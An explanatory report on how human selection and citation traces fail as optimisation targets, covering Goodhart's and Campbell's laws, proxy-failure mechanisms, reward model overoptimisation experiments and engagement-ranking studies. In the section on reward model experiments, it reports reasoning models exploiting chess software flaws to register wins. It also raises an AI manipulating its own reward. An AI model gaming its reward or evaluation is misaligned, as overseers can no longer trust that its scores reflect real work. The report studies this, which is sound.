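# Human selection and citation traces as optimisation targets: proxy optimisation and observe-only use

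## What are human selection and citation traces, and what is observe-only use?

Human selection and citation traces are records of people's ordinary choices. For example, a researcher cites a paper, a shopper clicks on one of ten search results, a chatbot user presses the thumbs-up button or comes back the next day, and an editor accepts or rewrites a suggested sentence. Computers log most of these acts automatically. The logs carry information about what is valuable, because people tend to pick, keep and return to things that serve them. Organisations therefore use them to assess scientists, order search results and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

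A trace can become less informative once somebody starts to reward it. One response is observe-only use, in which an organisation records and reads a trace for understanding or as a warning, but does not let it affect rewards, rankings, promotions or the choice between versions of a product. "Observe-only" is a working term in this report, not an established legal or technical one, and people can reasonably disagree about what it should cover.

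### A running example

Suppose a reader asks a company's AI research assistant whether a certain migraine drug works in children. The assistant searches the literature and offers three short summaries with references. The reader selects one, copies two sentences into a draft, corrects a figure, and later cites the summary in a published review. The company now has a record of the selection, the edit and the citation, although the reader was only trying to finish the review.

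The company wants summaries that are faithful to the papers and useful to the reader. This quality is the underlying value, G. No log contains it, and an expert might need an afternoon with the original papers to judge a single summary. So the company measures something easier, such as the share of summaries that readers go on to cite. That share is a proxy, M.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general situation, in which the goal G and the metric M each assign a number to every possible state of the world. The person in charge has incomplete knowledge of G and can act only on M. In the simplest case, M = G + error. For the research assistant, the error includes everything that changes the citation rate without improving the summaries, such as a summary's position on the screen, a confident tone, a famous name in the first line, or the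 reader's deadline. Some of this error is random, and some pushes the citation rate in the same direction every time.

An optimisation target is a quantity that a training process, ranking system, selection procedure or incentive scheme works to raise. A proxy need not be a target. For example, the citation rate is only a proxy if it is plotted on a chart and nothing depends on it, but it becomes a target if the assistant always puts the summary with the highest expected citation rate at the top of the screen. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related distinction in a footnote, reserving the word "metric" for a measure that someone uses to make decisions. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or adjusts outcomes to raise the proxy, and it ranges from negligible to very large.

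### Traces and requested judgements

The company could also pay a pharmacologist to score 200 summaries from 1 to 7, following written instructions. Her score is a judgement given on request. She knows that she is rating and what the question is, and she has time to check the references. The reader who cited the migraine summary was instead deciding what the draft needed.

Compared with paid ratings, traces cost almost nothing, cover the situations in which people actually use the product, and come from readers with something at stake, since a bad citation will embarrass the person who made it. But traces are ambiguous. A summary that nobody edits may be correct, or its readers may not have checked it. An edit may fix a factual error or swap one synonym for another. A thumbs-up falls between a trace and a paid rating because the button invites an opinion. It counts as a trace here because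 users press the button in passing, without pay or instructions, and only when they feel like it.

Survey answers can also become distorted when they are used as targets. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell predicted that once residents knew a survey would be used to evaluate a local government programme, political organisations would campaign over the answers much as they do over votes, and some respondents would exaggerate their complaints. A trace can change in the same way. A reader who learns that citations train the assistant may start citing to teach it something, and the citation is then no longer a by-product of ordinary work.

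### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Campbell's paper is also the source of Campbell's law. He presented a version of the paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Dartmouth College issued it in December 1976. The law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell limited these claims to the United States, at least at first, and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

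In one anecdote, some police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, or by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In another, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but stopped being good indicators when the scores became the goal.

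Campbell's comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago comes closest to a case for observe-only use. People trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. The comparison covers only two institutions in one city and relies largely on their reputations, so it supports the idea but does not establish it.

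Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968, asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. He and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship, both for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, and for a narrower measure called M1. The Bank preferred broad money as its main gauge and used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years, while the one for M1 stayed stable.

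Goodhart noticed that something similar had happened in most developed countries, and that the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He made this point in a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In the usual wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The British relationship could have failed without anyone gaming a statistic. Goodhart's explanation is that the new regime encouraged banks to compete for deposits with much higher interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. His critics blamed lax monetary policy.

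The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. The paper cites Hoskin (1996), who gave the law in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect a student to get one, the less they can learn from it about the differences between students.

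Strathern's wording suggests that a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target, while Campbell's describes a matter of degree. Campbell's version is more useful for traces because an organisation can use the same log in several quite different ways.

### Five uses of a trace

When the company only records the traces, it stores the selections, edits and citations and nobody looks at them unless something breaks, so there is almost no optimisation pressure on them.

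**Reporting.** Staff read a monthly chart of citation rates by subject. They may learn from it that lawyers rarely cite the summaries they select, and then interview some lawyers.

Citation traces can be used to raise an alarm. For example, software alerts an engineer that the citation rate has dropped by a fifth in a day, and she finds that an update has broken the links to the references.

**Choosing between versions.** The usual method is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Half the readers get the old assistant and half get a new one, and the company keeps whichever version earns more citations. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a clear difference in the citation rate can be attributed to the versions themselves, but a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better summaries.

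Training on a trace shapes the assistant itself, usually through reinforcement learning. The system produces an output and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The reward could be 1 when a reader cites a summary and 0 otherwise. Because readers are slow and training needs far more judgements than they can supply, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and use its scores as the reward. A reward model that learns from citations is a proxy for a proxy, because it predicts citations, which stand in for quality. Some developers train on traces deliberately, because a large supply of real choices can teach a system things that written instructions don't cover.

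The pressure rises through this list because each use depends more on the number. A chart may occasionally influence a decision. An A/B test selects one of a few versions, and reinforcement learning makes a long series of small adjustments towards a higher reward.

In public administration, Hood (2007) makes a similar distinction between targets, rankings and "intelligence" in *Public Service Management by Numbers*. Business of Government (2013) explains that intelligence means using numbers as background information for policy development, management intervention or user choice. The three uses do different kinds of damage. Targets produce threshold effects, where people reduce their effort once they reach the required level. Rankings avoid this but can still distort output, for example when teachers teach to the test. REF's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in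 Public Sector Management*, a case study of Hood's research, likewise stresses that the effects of one use do not carry over to all the others. This is a good reason to assess each use of a trace separately instead of asking whether measurement is harmful in general.

Observe-only use is narrower than what Hood calls intelligence. If the company published its citation rates so that customers could choose between rival assistants, this would count as intelligence under Hood's scheme, but the number would serve as a ranking and the company would have a strong incentive to raise it.

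### Where observe-only use ends

Observe-only use includes recording, reporting and raising an alarm, but not training or choosing between versions. Cases involving alarms can be hard to classify.

The engineer who found the broken links repaired them because broken links are bad for readers, whatever the citation rate. She used the trace only to decide where to look. If she had found nothing wrong and had withdrawn the update just to bring the citation rate back up, she would have been using the trace to choose the version. That use would no longer be observe-only, even if the company still called it monitoring. A workable test is whether the people involved could defend the decision without mentioning the trace.

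The test misses some optimisation pressure, though this pressure is weak compared with that of training. A team that investigates only when citations fall will, over the years, fix faults that reduce citations and overlook others, such as confident errors that readers rarely notice. A fixed alarm level can also act as a low target, since staff who know the level have a reason to keep citations just above it.

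### Three routes from a trace to behaviour

A trace can change what a system does through the training reward, through developers' decisions, or through the incentives of people who know that someone is measuring them. The training reward is the most direct route, because an algorithm alters the assistant without anyone needing to look at the number. Developers' decisions can have a similar effect more slowly, when a team keeps the versions that score well and drops the others. Incentives can affect behaviour even without AI, as when the Texarkana contractors responded to a test score. A scientist who wants more citations from the research assistant's users might rewrite her abstracts so that the assistant picks them up.

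| Use | Training reward | Developers' decisions | Incentives of measured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Closed | Closed while nobody looks | Open if people suspect a later use |
| Reporting | Closed | Partly open: charts shape priorities | Open if the report names people or teams |
| Raising an alarm | Closed | Partly open around the alarm level | Open for staff who know the level |
| Choosing between versions | Closed | Open | Open for anyone who gains when a version wins |
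| Training | Open | Open if developers also judge the result by the trace | Open for anyone who wants to steer the system |

A company that deletes citations from its training data has therefore dealt with one route and may have left the other two unchanged. Engineers can check whether a reward function contains a certain variable. It is harder to find out why a product team preferred one release to another, and hardest to remove the incentives, because they depend on what people believe. If engineers think the citation rate will count at their next performance review, they will try to raise it, even if the company has promised it will not count and means to keep the promise.

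## Why does optimising a correlated measure lose the value behind it?

Organisations choose a proxy because it rises and falls with the thing they care about. For example, among the summaries that the research assistant normally produces, the ones that readers cite more often tend to be better. But this correlation describes the summaries that existed before anyone began selecting for citations, and optimisation changes which summaries exist. A higher citation rate may therefore not mean better summaries, even when the original correlation is real and nobody cheats.

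Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional case, selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. In the extremal case, selection reaches unusual conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the value no longer holds. In the causal case, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks that relationship. In the adversarial case, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. The mechanisms often occur together, but they do very different amounts of damage.

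### Regressional: high scorers are partly lucky

Suppose a summary's citation score M equals its quality G plus an error. G and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between M and G is then 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Only about one summary in 430 reaches a score of M = 4. Such a summary could be superb with no luck (G = 4, error = 0) or very good with a lot of luck (G = 2, error = 2). The second combination is about 55 times as likely, because on a bell curve two fairly unusual values together are much more common than one extraordinary value. The expected value of G for a summary with this score is 2, half the score.

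In general, the expected G is M times a fraction: the variance of G divided by the sum of the variances of G and the error. The fraction is one half if the two variances are equal, and a quarter if the error has three times the variance of G.

So the proxy overstates the benefit to the company, but selection still helps. Summaries scoring 4 have an average quality of 2, which is better than about 98% of the original summaries, and those scoring 6 have an average quality of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this overstatement unavoidable, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores.

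A company that knows the variances can correct its expectations by discounting the scores. The discount can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a summary that few people have read might score 4 with an error variance of 3, which gives an expected quality of 1. A widely read summary that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5 and is the better choice.

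### What happens when errors can be very large

The result above depends on errors following a bell curve, where an error greater than 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Large errors may be more common when citations are the measure. For example, one popular reading list could bring a mediocre summary thousands of citations. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

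Suppose the error still has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the measure's correlation with quality is still 0.71, but large errors are more common. Doubling the size of an error now makes it only eight times rarer, and an error greater than 5 occurs about once in 1,300 cases. The table gives the average quality of the summaries that pass each cut-off.

| Summaries kept | Average G, bell-curve error | Average G, heavy-tailed error |
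|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| M of 3 or more | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| M of 4 or more | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| M of 10 or more | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| M of 100 or more | 50 | 0.03 |

At a cut-off of 3, the two kinds of error are almost indistinguishable. At 10, nearly every summary in the heavy-tailed column is there because of one extreme error. Because the error is independent of quality, the average quality of the selected summaries falls back towards the average of all summaries. Despite the strict cut-off, the company ends up with roughly what it would have got by choosing at random.

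Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this, assuming that error and value are independent, that value has a finite average, and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail than value. As the cut-off rises, the expected value of the items above it returns to the average for all items. But they also prove that if the independent error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected items rises without limit.

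Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore give opposite results under hard selection. The usual way of validating a trace, comparing it with expert ratings on a sample, can miss this difference. If the company's pharmacologist scored 200 summaries, the sample would probably contain no error greater than 5 even in the heavy-tailed case. She could correctly report a correlation of 0.71, and the company would still not know whether hard selection was safe.

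Heavy tails don't always make the highest scores worthless. Quality may have a heavy tail too, if a few papers are far more valuable than the rest. The worth of the highest scores then depends on which of the two tails is heavier.

### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) name the possible outcomes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They keep only the items whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off, then raise the cut-off towards its maximum. They introduce their model as G = M + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy, but their results use M = G + ξ, so a positive ξ makes an item look better than it is.

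| Outcome | Correlation between M and G among the items kept | Expected G among the items kept |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays above zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The bell-curve example is benign because average quality keeps improving as the cut-off rises. The correlation between citations and quality keeps shrinking, however, and is only about 0.27 among summaries scoring above 4. The citation rate is therefore useful for finding a shortlist but poor for ranking the summaries on it. The heavy-tailed example is weak because the expected quality of the winners remains far below the best available. Strictly, every strong case also meets the definition of weak.

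For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which error depends on value, with the largest errors where value is smallest. Value averages 1 across all items and cannot fall below 0. In one version, the items scoring above 100 have an expected value of about 0.0001. In another version, with a lighter-tailed error, their expected value is even lower, at about 0.000001. A lighter tail therefore does not guarantee safety when the worst items also have the largest errors.

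The later paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses "weak" and "strong" somewhat differently. It calls the outcome weak when the correlation tends to zero and optimisation becomes useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative and the expected goal declines. Its strong outcome doesn't require the goal to fall to its minimum. Judged by its correlation alone, the bell-curve example would count as weak on this definition, although selection never stops helping.

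Maier and colleagues argue that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, for two reasons. First, developers cannot write down the true goal, so they cannot inspect the tail of the error in advance. Second, the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. The first reason shows that developers can't rule out the strong outcome. Its likelihood depends on the second, which is a reasoned conjecture rather than a measurement.

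### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

Suppose the company uses edits instead of citations. Its summaries are normally 100 to 300 words long, and in that range the ones readers correct less often are better. The company then trains the assistant to minimise corrections. The summaries become shorter and vaguer until each is a single sentence that nobody corrects because it contains almost nothing to correct, such as "Studies of this drug in children have reported mixed results."

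Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The company may have learned an oversimplified relationship that was roughly right for the summaries it had seen, as when a curve looks straight over a short stretch. Or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, authors may cite a little-known summary only after checking it, but copy references to a famous one from each other. Citations would then indicate quality up to a certain level of fame, but only very weakly beyond it.

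*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs. For the research assistant, these could be a careful summary, a plain one and a rare, overconfident one. Each output has a true quality and a spurious score for features that attract approval without deserving it. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

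| Output | Initial probability | True quality (G) | Spurious score | Reward (M) | Error (M − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Plain | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Overconfident | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Before training, the expected quality is 0.743 and the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, so the reward looks excellent. Almost all of that correlation comes from the reward ranking the careful and plain summaries correctly. The overconfident summary has the lowest quality and the highest reward, but it is too rare to affect the correlation much.

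Training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure, which increases as λ decreases. Gans's formula gives the following results for several values of λ.

| Pressure | Share of overconfident summaries | Expected reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
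| λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| λ = 0.002 | Over 99% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training replaces plain summaries with careful ones, and quality rises. When few plain summaries are left, training can raise the reward only by replacing careful summaries with overconfident ones. Each replacement raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. Once λ is below about 0.008, the assistant is worse than it was before training. The reward rises throughout, so a team watching only the reward would see steady progress.

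The damage in this example occurs because the reward's error depends on output quality. The reward overrates the worst output and underrates the best. The example has no heavy tails, since every number in it lies between −0.28 and 1.

### Causal: acting on the proxy instead of the value

The company's attempts to raise the number can also break a correlation. Suppose good summaries lead readers to open the original paper, and readers who have opened it are more likely to cite the summary. The company notices that opened papers correlate with citations and makes the assistant open the paper automatically in a new window. More readers now see the paper and some of them cite the summary, but an open paper no longer indicates that the summary was good.

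A cruder intervention would attach a citation to every passage that a reader copies. The citation rate would jump, but the summaries would stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades. Similarly, if the company hid the edit button, the number of edits would fall without any change to the summaries.

The company may also act on something that causes both citations and quality. Suppose clear writing makes a summary both better and more likely to be cited. Training the assistant until every summary is equally clear may well improve quality. But citations tracked quality partly because clarity varied. Once it no longer does, the remaining differences in citations come mostly from other things, such as a summary's position on the screen. A second round of optimisation using the same trace could therefore be useless or harmful,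 even though the first was worthwhile.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can occur even when the person in charge understands the original relationship perfectly, because the intervention changes that relationship. More data from before the intervention would therefore not prevent the failure. The company would have to change something, measure quality directly afterwards, and check whether the trace still tracked quality.

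### Adversarial: other people know the proxy

The fourth mechanism requires a second party. Suppose the company pays freelance writers a bonus for every summary that readers leave unedited. The writers could check their facts more carefully, but it is quicker to write sentences that are too vague to correct. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

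However, no bonus is necessary. Suppose a drug manufacturer learns that the assistant favours papers with confident abstracts, whatever their quality, and puts its marketing claims only in such papers. Before the assistant selects anything, the claims are no more prominent than they would otherwise be. Once it starts selecting, it spreads them without being paid to. In the formal version, the outsider's influence acts through the error term of the company's proxy, so the harder the company selects, the more it serves the outsider.

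Adversarial error differs from luck because people who want to pass the company's cut-off will produce larger errors when it rises, while random errors stay the same size. A light-tailed error distribution may therefore become heavy-tailed once people care about the number. In principle, the AI system itself could also produce these errors, if it is capable enough to manipulate its own reward.

### Experiments with reward models

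The best-known measurements of over-optimisation are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive.

The researchers wanted to track the true value while training pushed up a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences, and used these as the proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, either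 by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of several candidate answers, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with simple formulas in d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a statistical measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. When the researchers picked the best of several candidates, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d).

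The researchers chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any faster.

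Gao and colleagues also related their curves to the four mechanisms. If regressional error of the bell-curve kind had been the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, but it fell. They thought extremal failure was the main cause, and gave answer length as an illustration. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to prefer length without limit. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

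The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy, so the results measure only the gap between two models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that reward models may closely resemble each other. If the gold model and the models trained to imitate it share a flaw, such as scoring confident prose too highly, the gold score will keep rising while the answers get worse for people.

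Later work has changed the explanation more than the basic finding. Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with open reward models, and used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards for the written texts looked roughly like a bell curve, but one test on the random strings was ambiguous. By their theorem, error that is light-tailed and independent of value should not cause over-optimisation. They therefore suggest that error and value are not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a more powerful search would find extreme rewards.

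Kwa and colleagues also give an example of how a light-tailed proxy can fail when its error depends on quality. Suppose quality, G, follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad items but noisy for mediocre ones, those with G between −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, almost every item with an extreme score will be a mediocre one with a large error. They put the expected quality of these items at 0 in the limit. The limit is actually 1, because a higher G still helps a mediocre item reach the cut-off, but they are right that selection cannot raise expected quality above the top of the mediocre range, however high the cut-off.

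The other change is that models now show adversarial failure, in which they deliberately manipulate a proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022 because their models were too weak, and they warned that their formulas might break down for stronger ones. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. The 2022 curves are therefore a poor guide to how far anyone can safely optimise such systems.

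### When maximising a proxy is harmful, and when it isn't

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, several features of the world matter, but the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one feature means less of another. The model includes no noise or cheating.

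Suppose the quality of a summary is x + y, where x is how readable it is and y is how faithful it is to the papers. The citation rate depends only on x. The developers have a limited budget, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be below 0. Quality is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

If they start with readability and faithfulness both at 3, they have budget left over and can raise readability to about 3.58 without lowering faithfulness, which brings quality from 6 to 6.58. After that, every gain in readability takes resources away from faithfulness. If they continue until the citation rate can't rise any further, readability reaches 4.25 and faithfulness falls to 0, so quality is 4.25, lower than when they started.

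This illustrates a theorem, which Neth takes from the earlier paper, that maximising the proxy pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. If any of those features were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it further to raise the proxy. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research improves at first, but eventually the staff flood the journals with variations on the same paper.

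The theorem alone does not show that the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to show this with a mathematical condition called compactness, which concerns the set of feasible states that reach any given level of value. Neth objects that, under this condition, optimisation is sure to do harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and in practice they may have a lower limit. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in such cases too.

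He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one of the neglected features is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best result. Actual Balance is a stronger condition on the starting point. It holds if some neglected feature is now above its minimum and any state in which that feature sank to its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually do more harm than leaving things alone.

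The two conditions differ if the developers start with a poor assistant, at x = 2 and y = 2, whose quality is 4. Maximising citations still destroys faithfulness, but overall quality rises slightly, to 4.25. Minimal Balance holds and Actual Balance does not. The developers have missed a much better assistant, but they haven't made theirs worse overall.

Neth also defines an ideal loss and an actual loss. The ideal loss is the gap between the best possible result and the result of maximising the proxy, here about 2.4. The developers should measure quality directly if doing so would cost less than that, in the same units. The actual loss is the starting quality minus the resulting quality. It is about 1.75 for the assistant that started with a quality of 6, and about −0.25, a small gain, for the one that started with 4.

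Maximising a proxy is sometimes harmless. If a unit of readability always took as much effort as a unit of faithfulness but was worth twice as much, it would be right to put all the effort into readability, and the citation rate and the quality would reach their maximum together. Optimising a proxy can also be harmless if the features it leaves out don't matter, or if the developers stop while the measured and unmeasured features are still improving or holding steady. Whether a trace is dangerous as a target thus depends on what it leaves out, how good those things already are, and how far the optimisation goes.

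Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for most things people care about, since the present state of the world usually contains some of everything that matters. This seems right for the research assistant. A company has more to lose if its summaries are already fairly faithful than if they are mostly invented. But his results cover only the end point of optimisation, not how long the early improvement lasts or how quickly the decline follows. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, both of which can make the decline start sooner.

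## Why are people's choices especially easy to optimise in the wrong way?

The four mechanisms of Goodhart's law can affect any proxy, even a thermometer reading. Human choices have further weaknesses. People can only choose from what a system shows them, and they tend to copy each other. They often click on things they would rather not see. They can't reward a quality they can't check, and the system that learns from their choices can also change what they choose next. In each case, the system being optimised helps to produce the errors in its own measurements. Those errors are therefore unlikely to be independent of quality, and independence was part of what made selection safe in the bell-curve example.

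### Position and popularity

Suppose the research assistant has two equally good summaries, and position bias leads readers to select the top one 70% of the time. The assistant puts the summary with more past selections on top. Whichever summary gets ahead early will stay on top, and after another 1,000 readers it will have gained about 700 selections while the other has gained about 300. A reward model trained on this log would rate the leading summary far above the other, and collecting more data would strengthen the mistake.

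Popularity bias is a related effect, in which people choose something because others have chosen it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured it in an online music market they set up. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they did not know. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them.

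The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds". Each world began with no downloads and displayed only its own counts, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

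The experiment had two formats. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top in the social influence worlds.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. The winners differed from world to world, although the songs and the kinds of people were the same. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. That experiment changed the layout and the order together, so it does not show how much of the increase came from position and how much from the counts. A company that ranks its results by popularity will usually have both problems.

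Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent condition. That share is still a trace, and it might differ from a music critic's judgement or a listener's opinion a year later. The experiment therefore shows how far choices can drift from what people would have picked on their own, and they could be even further from any deeper kind of value. The researchers also expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

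*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed some of them the songs' true popularity inverted. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best ones eventually recovered.

A thousand selections are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Showing some readers the summaries in random order, without any counts, would give the company a less biased sample. But if the existing ranking is useful, the company would be deliberately giving those readers a worse one.

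### What people click on and what they say they want

Even a choice that nobody else has influenced may be a poor guide to what a person values. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their actions, from stated preferences, which they give when asked directly. Social media ranking relies mostly on revealed preferences. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

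Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

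The chronological list already reflects people's decisions about whom to follow, so comparing it with the algorithm's list shows what engagement-based ranking adds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where a positive number means a higher value under engagement-based ranking.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
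| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing group | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was somewhat useful as a guide. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, and a team that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users liked the algorithm better.

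The results also contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious with the algorithm. They had assumed that a platform which tests for returning users would favour pleasant content. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the algorithm's list, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preferences thus reduced anger, but may have made what users saw more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties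 in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the user's own side did not increase.

These findings have limits. The re-ranking could use only a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. People who feel worse about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet may not keep feeling that way. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on how users felt about the other side.

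An audit at a single moment also can't detect how ranking changes what people write. Facebook is a well-known example. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which it described as posts from friends and family that started conversations, and it began to give more weight to comments and reshares. Angry posts also start conversations. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that European political parties had told Facebook the change was pushing them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

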